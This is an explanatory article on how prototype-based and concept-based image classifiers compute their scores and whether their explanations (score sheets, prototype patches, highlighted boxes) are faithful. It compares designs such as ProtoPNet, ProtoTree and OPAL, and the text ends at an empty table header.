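# Resemblance or objects: how concept-based image classifiers reach their decisions, and what their explanations show

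## What is the difference between classifying by resemblance and classifying by objects?

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a label from a fixed list, such as the species of a bird or the kind of room. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which compute the label through millions of multiplications that nobody can read as a reason. Some researchers therefore build networks whose last steps are simple enough to serve as an explanation, while others fit an explanation to an existing network. Either way, the explanation is often a score sheet, which lists items and the points each one adds to a label or takes from it. The items may be stored examples that the picture resembles or things that it contains.

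A photograph shows a bedroom with a bed and a lamp but no sink. One score sheet for the label "bedroom" shows whole photographs of other bedrooms, each with a number for how closely the new photograph resembles it. Another shows a box around the pillows, a small cut-out from an old photograph, and a number for how closely the boxed area resembles the cut-out. A third uses only words, listing a bed, a lamp and the absence of a sink.

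The picture sheets depend on a measure of resemblance. Comparing pixels works poorly, because moving the camera a step to the left changes nearly every pixel even though the room is the same. The network instead compares images after its layers have turned each image, or a piece of it, into a vector (a list of numbers). The space of all such vectors is the *latent space*, and training shapes it so that images with the same label tend to lie close together. A *patch* is a small region of the image, or the latent vector at the matching position in the network's grid. A *prototype* is a stored latent vector, usually taken from a training image, that the network compares with new ones. The word sheet depends instead on *concepts*, which are properties that people can name, such as "bed" or "red wing", and that the network uses as steps towards its decision.

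### One sum behind all three sheets

The sheets look very different, yet the same formula produces them all:

score of class k = Σⱼ w(k, j) · s(j, x)

Here x is the image and j runs over the items on the sheet. The number s(j, x) is what the classifier measures for item j in the image, and the weight w(k, j) sets how much that item counts for or against class k. The classifier picks the class with the highest score. Only the meaning of s(j, x) differs between sheets.

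Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, built a network that compares whole images with prototypes, and tested it on handwritten digits with 15 prototypes. Their s(j, x) is the squared distance in latent space between image x and prototype j. This distance is smaller when the resemblance is closer, so a prototype that favours a class needs a negative weight. In the simplest version, each class has one prototype, with weight −1 for its own class and 0 for every other. The class with the highest sum is then the one whose prototype is nearest to the image.

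With cut-outs, s(j, x) is the similarity score between prototype j and the image patch closest to it. ProtoPNet, the "prototypical part network" that Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, works this way.

When the concepts are words, s(j, x) can simply be 1 if the object is in the picture and 0 if it is not. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives a score sheet for the label "bedroom" with 37 concepts. A bed adds 4.2 points, a windowpane 0.8 and a cushion 0.4, while a sofa subtracts 1.3 and a sink 0.6. A room with a bed, a windowpane and a cushion gets 5.4 points from those entries, and adding a sink would lower that to 4.8. A lamp makes no difference because the sheet has no entry for lamps, although a sconce subtracts 0.9. Sky adds 1.3, more than anything except the bed, though few people would give it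 as a reason for calling a room a bedroom.

A classifier works by resemblance when s(j, x) measures how close the input is to a stored case, and by objects when s(j, x) tracks whether a kind of object is present or how many there are. The arithmetic that follows is the same in both cases, and no easier to read in one than in the other. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out that comparing an input with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than an ordinary linear classifier. They argue that interpretability depends on how the designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real images and check them.

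### Three choices that the contrast runs together

The contrast between resemblance and objects is slightly too simple because it combines three separate choices. A designer must choose which piece of the image to examine (the whole, a patch or an object), how to match that piece (by closeness to a stored case or with a detector for a category), and whether to explain the result in pictures or words. These choices don't come in fixed sets, though people tend to assume that whole scenes go with closeness and pictures, and objects with detectors and words.

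The piece of the image being examined causes the most confusion. ProtoPNet compares patches, though it is natural to suppose that a prototype network compares a new scene with entire stored scenes. Some prototype networks do work on whole images, including the digit network of Li, Liu and colleagues. Another is Prototypical Networks, a method for learning from a handful of examples that averages whole-image vectors into one prototype per class. Its usual short name, ProtoNet, is one letter away from ProtoPNet. In ProtoPNet's bird experiments, the feature grid had 7 by 7 positions, and each prototype filled one of them. Chen and colleagues first tested ProtoPNet on cars and on 200 bird species, with each training photograph cropped to the bird, rather than on scenes. Their worked example has one prototype for the head of a clay-colored sparrow and another for the head of a Brewer's sparrow.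 Because a head is a part of an object and has a name, anyone who read "clay-colored sparrow head: strong match" on a score sheet, without the picture, would take it for the output of an object-based classifier.

Matching is also less clear-cut than it sounds, because an object detector relies only on appearance. A bed detector, for example, is a function trained to give high values on beds and low values elsewhere. *Object Bank*, a scene classifier that Li, Su and colleagues published in 2010, runs 200 ready-made detectors over an image. Most are for objects such as tables and cars, and a texture classifier handles materials such as sky and sand. Each detector works at 12 sizes and in 21 overlapping regions, which gives 50,400 numbers in total, and a linear classifier turns these into a scene label. Each detector learned its category from one or two hundred example images, and it responds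 to new things that look similar to those examples by its own measure. This is a kind of resemblance, though there is no single stored example to show.

A line of algebra brings the two even closer. For a latent patch z and a prototype p,

‖z − p‖² = ‖z‖² − 2 z·p + ‖p‖²

The squared distance between a latent patch z and a prototype p is ‖z‖² − 2z·p + ‖p‖², and an ordinary network filter with weights p computes only the product z·p. If all the latent patches have the same length, the first and last terms are constant for a given prototype, so ranking patches by closeness to p gives the same order as ranking them by the filter's output. Chen and colleagues describe their prototype layer as a convolution with squared distance in place of the usual product. They also require each filter to be identical to the latent vector of a real training patch. Without this constraint, a filter would still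 detect a pattern, but there would be no training patch to show as its picture.

Classifying by resemblance and classifying by objects can each use either pictures or words. PIP-Net, a later relative of ProtoPNet, learns to score patches directly, and the training patches with the highest scores then serve as its prototypes. According to the overview *xAI-CV* (2025), its explanation takes the form "contains patches A, B, and C", which is like a list of objects with pictures in place of names. Conversely, *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) describes a classifier that uses named concepts but matches by resemblance. It first predicts the concepts from the image, then picks the class whose stored concept profile is closest. Suppose the profile for "bedroom" is bed 1, lamp 1, sink 0, and the network's predictions for a photograph are 0.9, 0.7 and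 0.1. The mismatches are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1, smaller than for a bathroom profile with a sink and no bed. The photograph is then classified as a bedroom both because it contains a bed and a lamp and because it resembles the stored bedroom profile.

Scene recognition had mixed cases before any of these networks. *Modeling the shape of the scene* (Oliva and Torralba, 2001) classifies scenes without finding objects, by estimating properties of the overall layout such as openness and roughness. These properties are nameable concepts but not objects. *Recognizing Indoor Scenes* (Quattoni and Torralba, 2009) argues that layout is enough to recognize a corridor but not a bookstore, which people recognize by what is in it. Its classifier stores prototype scenes in which annotators outlined objects, such as beds and lamps, without naming them, so the model has no labels for these objects. To compare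 a new picture with a prototype, the classifier finds the best match for each outlined region near the same position. It then adds the weighted distances for these matches to a weighted distance for the overall layout, and converts the total into a similarity. The class score is a weighted sum of the similarities to all the prototypes, the same form as before.

*Object Bank* later scored 37.6 per cent on Quattoni and Torralba's collection of 67 kinds of indoor scene, compared with 26 per cent for the best earlier result. Li, Su and colleagues attribute the gain to objects, arguing that a living room and a bedroom differ less in overall texture than in their furniture and its arrangement. But the two systems differ in much more than the naming of objects, so the comparison cannot show how much the names contributed.

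Even an explanation made up entirely of object words doesn't show which part of the image the classifier examined. A concept bottleneck model, which predicts named concepts and then computes the class from those predictions alone, usually predicts the concepts from an encoding of the whole image. *Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025) treats this as a defect and proposes cutting out the individual objects first, then scoring the concepts on each cut-out as well as on the full image. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (Sinha and Zhang, 2025) describes an experiment that gives some support to this concern. When researchers masked the part of the image that held a concept, the models still reported certain concepts that the mask had completely hidden, so a model that reports a bed may be relying partly on the rest of the room.

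| Classifier | Piece examined | Matching | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit network of Li, Liu and colleagues | Whole image | Distance to prototypes | Pictures |
| ProtoPNet | Patch | Closeness to stored training patches | Pictures |
| PIP-Net | Patch | Learned patch detectors | Pictures |
| Indoor scenes, Quattoni and Torralba | Outlined objects and whole image | Distance to stored scenes | Pictures |
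| Scene layout, Oliva and Torralba | Whole image | Estimates of named properties | Words |
| *Object Bank* | Objects | Category detectors | Words |
| Usual concept bottleneck model | Whole image | Concept detectors | Words |
| Concept profiles, 2025 | Whole image | Concept detectors, then distance to a stored profile | Words |

The label "concept-based" covers both kinds of classifier. Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, recognise four types of concept: attributes that people define, clusters that the network finds for itself, pieces of text that describe a class, and prototypes. They include prototypes because a hooked beak cut from a training photograph is higher-level than a pixel. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, also place prototype networks among the approaches that build concepts into a model,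 but separate them from concept bottleneck models because prototype networks rely on learned examples and do not explicitly predict concepts. Both usages are reasonable, but a reader cannot tell from the label alone what a classifier's s(j, x) measures.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

Reading the score sheet may not settle that either. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of explanations. Their article is about language software, but the definitions also apply to images. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing, and *faithful* if it accurately reflects how the model reached its answer. It can have either property without the other. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that has nothing to do with how the software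 arrived at it. They suggest that this may be the worst case. An explanation that made no sense would at least put the judge on guard.

The published "bedroom" sheet lists objects, but the network it describes may classify by resemblance. Ramaswamy and colleagues made such sheets by running a trained scene classifier on a probe dataset, a separate set of images in which people had labelled the objects, and fitting a weighted sum that predicts the network's output from those labels. The "+4.2 bed" therefore means that the network tends to output "bedroom" when a person has marked a bed. A network that detects beds would produce that pattern, but so would one that responds to carpet, soft light and a low ceiling, if those usually come with beds.

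They then checked whether the concepts on such sheets are easier to learn than the labels they are supposed to explain, as they should be if the network uses the concepts to reach the label. The concepts were often harder to learn. For example, one sheet explained "bathroom" by toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, all of which were harder to learn than "bathroom" itself. This counts against the idea that the network first detects the toilet and then infers the bathroom from it, but doesn't refute it, because the comparison was uneven. The figures for the rooms came from the fully trained scene network, while those for the concepts came from a simple linear model using a different network's features.

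A sheet that the network itself computes is more reliable. Li, Liu and colleagues call their explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes", and this is true of the sum, since the distances and weights on the sheet are the ones that decide the label. But a reader can still misinterpret an exact sum. Someone who sees two pairs of pillows side by side concludes that the network matched pillows, when the number shows only that two vectors lie close together, perhaps because both patches are white or have the same slanting edge.

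Checking whether an explanation is faithful takes experiments, and few researchers have done them. Of the 101 core papers that Le and colleagues examined, 26 offer explicit explanations by stored cases or parts, and only four of those include tests of whether the explanations are faithful.

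## How does a prototype network reach a decision?

In a prototype network, the readable last steps run from the latent vectors to the label.

### From whole images to patches

In the whole-image digit network of Li and colleagues, a stack of layers called the encoder compresses the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit into a vector of 40 numbers. The network then measures the distance from this vector to each of its prototypes. A second stack, the decoder, turns 40 numbers back into a picture. The two stacks train together, so the decoder can draw any point in the latent space, including a prototype that doesn't exactly match any actual digit.

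Training penalises wrong labels and poor redrawing. Two further terms keep the prototypes in useful places:

R₁ = the average, over all prototypes, of the squared distance to the nearest training image

R₂ = the average, over all training images, of the squared distance to the nearest prototype

R₁ keeps every prototype close to a real image, so that the decoder produces a recognisable picture. R₂ spreads the prototypes out, so that every image has one nearby. Li and colleagues tested both terms on the task of classifying computer-rendered cars by which of 11 directions they faced. Without R₁, the decoded prototypes no longer looked like real images, and without R₂, some of them became near-copies of one another.

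The readable last steps reduce accuracy only slightly. The network scored 99.22 per cent on digits, against 99.24 for a version with an ordinary layer in place of the prototypes. It scored 93.5 per cent on the cars, against 94.2.

The prototype pictures were less dependable than the network's accuracy. One digit prototype looks something like a 2 when decoded, yet its weights favour 7 and 8 more strongly than 2. The car prototypes all had the same average colour, and the prototypes for clothing pictures lacked details such as stripes and collars. Li and colleagues conclude that the network had learned to ignore features irrelevant to the task. That may be right, but a decoder too weak to draw fine detail would have produced the same pictures.

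Chen and colleagues report that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototype images when the training data are natural images. The underlying weakness, according to Narayanan and Bergen (2024) in *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences*, is that a decoded prototype is not guaranteed to correspond to a plausible instance.

ProtoPNet needs no decoder because each prototype can be shown as its corresponding training patch. Chen and colleagues also made each prototype represent a patch instead of a whole image, which allows a finer comparison. For example, the head of a new bird can match the head in one training photograph while its wing matches the wing in another.

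### From photograph to class score

ProtoPNet begins with the convolutional layers of a standard image network, called the *backbone*. Chen and colleagues used six backbones from three families (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet), all previously trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and added two small layers on top. Together, these layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid, with a vector of 128, 256 or 512 numbers at each position. These 49 vectors are the latent patches. Each corresponds roughly to a square of 32 by 32 pixels but also contains information from the surrounding area.

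Every bird species has ten prototypes, which makes 2,000 for the 200 species. The network computes the squared distance d² from each prototype to each of the 49 patches and converts it into a similarity score:

similarity = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The very small constant ε keeps the score finite when a patch and a prototype coincide. Squared distances of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01 give similarities of about 0.1, 0.7, 2.4 and 4.6. The score hardly distinguishes between poor matches and worse ones, but it rises steeply as a match becomes nearly exact, so one very close match can outweigh several loose ones.

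For each prototype, the network keeps only the highest of the 49 scores. The position of the best match on the grid makes no difference, and a second match elsewhere adds nothing. If a prototype stored the corner of a pillow, a dormitory with six beds would get the same points from it as a room with one bed, as long as the best match was equally close. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 53 papers on this family of networks, lists two general limits that follow from the design. The networks cannot count how often a prototype occurs, and they do not capture how the matches relate to one another.

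The network then computes each class score with the weighted sum that all the score sheets share, using these highest similarities as s(j, x). A standard function called *softmax* turns the class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. These probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores.

In the sparrow example, the photograph shows a clay-colored sparrow. The prototype for that species' head gets a similarity of 3.954, and the one for a Brewer's sparrow's head gets 1.447. When ε is small enough to ignore, the formula runs backwards as

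d² = 1 / (e^similarity − 1)

which gives squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31. The Brewer's sparrow head is thus about 16 times as far away in squared distance, or four times in plain distance, and still earns more than a third as many points. With a weight of 1, the two heads add 3.954 points to clay-colored sparrow and 1.447 to Brewer's sparrow.

Chen and colleagues give a total score of 27.895 for clay-colored sparrow, so the bird's head accounts for about a seventh of it. The albatross, bunting, cardinal and yellowthroat in the same illustration have totals between 4.7 and 5.7. The illustration doesn't show a total for Brewer's sparrow, the species a birdwatcher would most want to rule out.

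A second example, a red-bellied woodpecker, comes with part of its score sheet. The first prototype matches the bird's head, and the second matches its wing.

| Candidate species | Similarity | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| **Total, including rows not shown** | | | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
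| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| **Total, including rows not shown** | | | **16.886** |

The three rows shown for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.9 of its 32.7 points, so nearly half of the total comes from rows that the published sheet leaves out. The head and the wing together account for only 12.6 points. The wrong species scores almost 17 points from moderate matches alone.

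The red-bellied woodpecker scores 15.85 points higher than the red-cockaded woodpecker, which softmax converts into odds of about 7.6 million to one in its favor. These odds reflect the scale of the scores more than the network's reliability, since networks of this kind misclassify roughly one bird in five.

### Three stages of training

The arithmetic above uses distances in the latent space, so its results can only be as good as that space. Chen and colleagues train the network in three stages, which they can repeat.

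In the first stage, the backbone and the prototypes learn together. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, there are two costs:

- The *cluster cost* takes the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, and averages it over all the images.
- The *separation cost* does the same with the prototypes of all other classes and puts a minus sign in front.

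Lowering the cluster cost pulls each image towards a prototype of its own class, and lowering the separation cost pushes it away from prototypes of other classes. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, trained ProtoPNet with a weight of 0.8 on the cluster cost and 0.08 on the separation cost.

Neither cost uses labels for parts such as heads or wings; the network learns from the species labels alone. An image satisfies the cluster cost if at least one of its patches is close to one of the ten prototypes for its class. If the prototypes come to represent recognisable parts, it is because those parts help to distinguish the species.

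The weights of the final sum stay fixed during this stage, at 1 between a class and its own prototypes and at −0.5 between a class and everyone else's. Chen and colleagues explain that the negative weights make it costly for a patch to lie near a prototype of the wrong class. They do, but a weight of zero would also make it costly. Write Sₖ for the total similarity to the prototypes of class k, and S for the total similarity to all prototypes. Then

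score of class k = Sₖ − 0.5 (S − Sₖ) = 1.5 Sₖ − 0.5 S

The term 0.5 S is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax. The negative weights only increase the differences between classes by half and don't change the order of the classes.

After the first stage, each prototype is a vector with no corresponding picture. The second stage, *projection*, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class. To show this patch to a person, the program enlarges the prototype's 7 by 7 map of similarity scores to the size of the photograph and draws the smallest rectangle around the top 5 per cent of values. This rectangle does not always mark the pixels on which the score depended.

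Moving a prototype changes all the scores in which it takes part, so projection could spoil what the network has learned. Chen and colleagues prove a limit to the damage for images that the network classified correctly beforehand. The theorem assumes that each prototype moves only a small fraction of its distance to the image's nearest patch, that this patch remains the nearest one, and that the prototypes of the correct class were already fairly close to the image. It also assumes that every class has the same number of prototypes, m, with weights of 1 for its own prototypes and 0 for the rest. Then the correct class can lose at most Δ points, and any other class can gain at most Δ, where

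Δ = m · log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and δ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the prototypes may move. If the correct class was ahead by at least 2Δ, the label stays the same.

The theorem guarantees that projection does not change the label of an image that the network classified correctly and with a large enough lead, provided that the prototypes do not move far. With ten prototypes per class, the required lead, 2Δ, is between 13.9 and 16.2 points, depending on δ. A lead like the woodpecker's 15.85 is enough for some values of δ but not for others, and an image with a lead of five points gets no guarantee. The bound is also loose, because it allows each class's score to change by 6.9 points even when δ is close to 0 and the prototypes hardly move.

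The theorem concerns only labels, not whether the patch that replaces a prototype looks like what the prototype had come to represent. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024) note in *This Looks Better than That* that projection may also lower accuracy early in training before the effect settles down. They therefore project repeatedly and stop only after three consecutive projections bring no improvement.

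The third stage adjusts only the weights of the final sum. A penalty on the absolute size of the weights between a class and other classes' prototypes drives most of them to about zero. The network therefore relies less on reasoning of the form "it is this species because it doesn't look like that one", as Chen and colleagues intended. The weights between a class and its own prototypes can move away from 1, which is why the woodpecker sheet has weights such as 1.180 and 1.046.

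Some prototypes represent the background instead of the bird. Chen and colleagues found that the training patches nearest to these prototypes usually come from images of several species, so a program can find and delete such prototypes.

### Accuracy with and without prototypes

Chen and colleagues compared ProtoPNet with the same backbones without a prototype layer, using CUB-200-2011, a standard collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. With ResNet-34, the prototypes lowered accuracy from 82.3 to 79.2 per cent. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points with ResNet-152, 2.1 with DenseNet-161 and 0.3 with DenseNet-121. With the two older VGG backbones, the prototypes raised accuracy by 1.5 and 2.9 points.

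These figures are for photographs that the researchers cropped using boxes supplied with the collection. On full photographs, accuracy fell by about five points, from 78.0 to 72.7 per cent with VGG-19, from 80.2 to 74.4 with DenseNet-121 and from 80.1 to 75.7 with DenseNet-161. The boxes also gave the network the object's location, which an object-based classifier would have to find for itself.

Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent on cropped photographs and 80.8 per cent on full ones. The result is still a sum of prototype scores, but each species has 30 prototypes instead of ten.

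### What later networks changed

Willard and colleagues divide every prototype network into three modules. The backbone turns the image into latent patches, the prototype layer compares the patches with the prototypes, and the prediction head turns the similarities into class scores. Most successors to ProtoPNet replace one module and keep the other two.

#### Sharing prototypes between classes

A clay-colored sparrow and a Brewer's sparrow may have almost the same feet, but ProtoPNet cannot use one prototype for both species. *ProtoPShare*, by Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020), starts from a trained ProtoPNet and merges prototypes step by step, so that classes can share them and fewer are needed. Which prototypes are merged depends on the data.

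ProtoPool, a later network from the same group, learns the sharing during training. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, describe how it works. All classes draw on one pool of prototypes, and each class has a fixed number of slots. At first a slot holds a blend of many prototypes:

value of slot = Σᵢ qᵢ · gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the score of prototype i, and the shares qᵢ add up to 1. Training gradually pushes one share towards 1 and the others towards 0, until each slot holds a single prototype. An extra loss term discourages a class from filling two slots with the same prototype.

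ProtoPool also changes the score to the highest similarity on the grid minus the average similarity. A prototype that matches one spot at 4.0 and averages 0.5 over the grid scores 3.5, whereas one that matches the whole grid at about 4.0 scores close to 0. This favours small, distinctive details over textures that fill the picture.

Sharing prototypes between classes would matter more for rooms than for birds. Lamps, for example, occur in bedrooms, living rooms and hotel lobbies. ProtoPNet's separation cost discourages prototypes for objects that several kinds of room share. A "bedroom" prototype that matched lamps in general would also match many living rooms, so the cost would penalise it. A shared pool does not require each prototype to belong to a single class, so a general lamp prototype could serve all three kinds of room, though no result shows that one would form.

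#### A tree in place of the sum

ProtoTree replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. In a simplified example from Narayanan and Bergen, the network first checks for a red beak and, if it finds one, looks for a blue wing. Each check compares the image with one prototype, and the path through the tree is the explanation. The tree is "soft", meaning that the image follows each branch to a degree set by its similarity to the prototype.

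ProtoPNet's last training stage tries to remove negative evidence, while in ProtoTree a missing part sends the image down a different branch of the tree and may decide its class. For a room, finding no bed and then finding a sink is a natural path to "bathroom". Each answer is still based on the distance to a stored patch, even though the path sounds like reasoning about objects.

#### Angles and movable parts

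A ProtoPNet prototype is a single rigid vector. *Deformable ProtoPNet* (Donnelly, Barnett and Chen, 2022) instead builds each prototype from several smaller parts that can shift relative to one another from image to image, so one prototype can fit a bird with its head up or down.

A shifted part may land between grid positions, where the network has no latent vector. The usual remedy is to average the four surrounding vectors, but an average is generally shorter than the vectors that go into it. For instance, the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1) is (0.5, 0.5), whose length is only 0.71. Donnelly and colleagues instead average the squares of the numbers and take the square root, which gives (0.71, 0.71) and a length of 1. They prove that this method preserves length whenever the four vectors have the same length.

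Deformable ProtoPNet also compares vectors by *cosine similarity*, which measures the angle between them and ignores their lengths. Willard and colleagues compared the original ProtoPNet, ProtoPNet with cosine similarity, and ProtoPNet with both cosine similarity and movable parts. They searched for good training settings for each, using the same amount of computation. Cosine similarity outperformed the original distance on all six backbones, and even the first settings tried with it beat the best settings found for the original distance. Adding movable parts made little further difference.

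One of their networks reached 86.2 per cent on uncropped birds with 253 prototypes, barely more than one per species. In *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues later found the same advantage in five designs, including ProtoTree and Deformable ProtoPNet. The two papers share many authors, so the second is not an independent check, but the results are consistent. They suggest that some of the progress credited to new architectures came from a change to one line of arithmetic and more careful tuning.

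#### Transformer tokens

ProtoViT, from 2024, uses a vision transformer as its backbone, a network that cuts the image into squares and represents each one by a vector called a token. These tokens replace ProtoPNet's latent patches. According to Elhadri and colleagues, ProtoViT splits each prototype into smaller sub-prototypes and filters out the irrelevant ones, so prototypes no longer have a fixed size and shape.

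Tokens exchange information in every layer of a transformer. By the time ProtoViT compares a token with a prototype, the vector for one square can carry information from anywhere in the image, so it is harder to tell what the prototype has matched.

#### Two designs from 2026

*ProtoQuant* (Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues, 2026) leaves the backbone unchanged. In the first stage, it builds a *codebook* of prototypes without using labels, with about ten times as many entries as classes. It assigns each latent patch from the training images to the entry with the highest cosine similarity, and moves each entry towards the patches assigned to it. Each entry therefore ends up near the middle of a group of similar patches. It need not match any of them exactly, so the network illustrates it with the nearest training patches. In the second stage, the network learns a weighted sum with no negative weights.

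ProtoQuant's matching step also differs from ProtoPNet's. At each grid position, a softmax across the codebook entries makes their scores add up to 1. If the codebook had only two entries, a patch with cosine similarities of 0.9 and 0.7 to them would get the same scores as a patch with 0.3 and 0.1, because softmax depends only on the difference between the similarities. A high score therefore means that an entry matches the patch better than the other entries do, though the match may still be weak.

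*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) goes further and fixes the prototypes before training starts. Each prototype is an axis of a coordinate system, and each class gets five, so 200 species have 1,000 axes, all at right angles to one another. The network produces a grid of scores for each axis, then applies a softmax across the axes at every position, so that a higher score for one axis lowers the others. It keeps the highest score for each axis and scales the resulting vector of 1,000 numbers to length 1. The class score is minus the distance from this vector to the class's *anchor*, a vector that gives equal weight to the class's five axes.

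If all five parts of a species register equally and nothing else does, the list matches the anchor and the distance is 0. If only one of the five registers, the distance is 1.05. The distance to every other species is 1.41 in both cases, so one part is enough for the network to choose the species, but the network still gains by finding all five. Training takes a single stage with one loss function and no projection.

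OPAL is a set of learned patch detectors whose output is called prototypes. Each prototype is an axis, and the network learns which patches to assign to it. The prototypes contain nothing from any training image. The patches shown to a user come from the new image and from other images of the same class. ProtoPNet stores patches and measures distances to them, so the phrase "this looks like that" describes its arithmetic more literally than OPAL's.

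### Current accuracy, and the missing scenes

The table gives percentage accuracy on CUB-200-2011. The figures for ProtoPShare and ProtoTree come from Carretero and colleagues, and those for ProtoPool and ProtoViT from Janusz and colleagues.

| Network | Main change from ProtoPNet | Backbone | Accuracy | Backbone alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet (cropped birds) | None | ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
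| ProtoPShare | Merged prototypes | – | 74.7 | – |
| ProtoTree | Decision tree | – | 82.2 | – |
| ProtoPool | Shared pool | ResNet-50 | 85.5 | 84.5 |
| ProtoViT | Transformer tokens | DeiT-Small | 85.4 | 86.9 |
| ProtoQuant | Codebook, untouched backbone | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| OPAL | Fixed axes | ConvNeXt-Tiny | 85.6 | 84.2 |

The accuracies in these rows cannot be compared fairly. ProtoQuant and OPAL use the same backbone, but without prototypes it scored 88.4 per cent for Janusz and colleagues and only 84.2 for Carretero and colleagues. This gap of 4.2 points is larger than the effect of either prototype design. ProtoQuant is two points more accurate than OPAL, even though OPAL improves on its own baseline and ProtoQuant is slightly below its own. Carretero and colleagues also compare older networks with their ConvNeXt-Tiny baseline, although their figure of 79.2 for ProtoPNet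 matches the original result with the much older ResNet-34. OPAL's best result on birds, 86.9 per cent, used a different backbone, EfficientNet-V2 L, which scored 84.1 alone.

On these numbers, using prototypes no longer lowers accuracy much, though keeping explanations short may still do so. ProtoQuant's peak of 87.8 per cent depends on the full codebook. When Janusz and colleagues limited each species to its ten most heavily weighted entries, accuracy dropped to 67.2 per cent. Further training brought a ten-entry version back up to 86.1 per cent.

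Nearly all of this evidence concerns birds, cars, pets and flowers. In *PIP-Net*, Nauta (2023) describes ProtoPNet, ProtoTree, ProtoPShare and ProtoPool as designed only for telling apart bird species and types of car. Willard and colleagues used birds and dogs. Carretero and colleagues tested OPAL on birds, cars, dogs, flowers, and breeds of cats and dogs. Schlinge and colleagues tested ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net on two somewhat different tasks, though both still involved animals. In one, the backgrounds differed between the training and test photographs. In the other, the networks had to predict 49 visible attributes of the animals instead of their species.

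None of these studies used a dataset of scenes. ImageNet comes closest, since its thousand categories are mostly objects but include a few places, such as libraries and lakesides. ProtoQuant scored 82.9 per cent on it with its largest backbone, against 84.1 per cent for the backbone alone, but these overall scores don't show how accurately it classified the places.

A prototype network that works on birds will not necessarily work on rooms. A bird photograph has one subject, which a box can isolate, and a program can prune away everything outside the box as background. No box can separate subject from background in a bedroom, because the carpet, the wallpaper and the light from the window belong to the room as much as the bed does. A prototype on any of them could legitimately add points. Elhadri and colleagues reproduce the closest thing to a test, a ProtoPNet that sorted pictures of neighbourhoods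 by house price. Its prototypes were large patches that each covered several elements of the view, and a person looking at them could not tell which element had produced the points.

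## Does the highlighted patch show where the evidence came from?

Separate code draws ProtoPNet's box after the network has computed the score. The code enlarges the 7 by 7 similarity map by smooth interpolation and boxes the pixels at or above the 95th percentile. Whatever the prototype or the backbone, these pixels make up about five per cent of the image, which is about 2,500 pixels, or the area of a square 50 pixels wide. If the highest values lie in two separate places, the box covers both and everything between them.

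Chen and colleagues justify the method by noting that the map keeps the spatial layout of the network's grid, so a high value in the upper right of the map corresponds to the upper right of the photograph. The centre of each cell matches that place in the photograph, but the layout does not show how far around the centre the network gathered its information. A reader who sees a box around a sparrow's head, or around the pillows on a bed, concludes that the network matched a part. If the score also depended on the branch behind the bird or on the rest of the room, the network was comparing larger scenes.

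### How much of the image one cell can depend on

The *receptive field* of a value in a network is the set of pixels that can affect it. After one layer of 3 by 3 filters, the field is 3 by 3 pixels. A second layer widens it to 5 by 5. Each time the network halves the height and width of its grid, later layers widen the field twice as fast.

In VGG-16, one of ProtoPNet's backbones, each cell in the final 7 by 7 grid can depend on a square 212 pixels wide. The middle cell nominally covers 32 by 32 pixels, or 2 per cent of the image, but it can depend on 90 per cent of it. A corner cell can depend on about 30 per cent, because much of its square falls outside the photograph.

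On average, each of the 49 cells can depend on 52.5 per cent of the image, which matches the figure for this backbone in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024). The figure is 70 per cent for VGG-19 and 100 per cent for most of the other backbones in this family, where every cell can depend on every pixel. Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues conclude that the existing networks localise to the whole image in most cases. They also object to the interpolation, because a smooth map made from 49 numbers leads non-experts to believe that the network scored individual pixels.

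The calculation does not fully support the conclusion about the whole image. A receptive field is only an upper limit on which pixels can affect a feature, and pixels near its centre usually count for much more than those at its edge. Measuring how much the distant pixels count takes an experiment.

### Changing only the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested this on the test photographs of CUB-200-2011. For each bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew its box. They then used an optimisation procedure to alter only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps, each chosen to lower that prototype's score. If the score depended only on the pixels inside the box, these changes could not have affected it.

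| Network | Similarity score lost | Shift of the box | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
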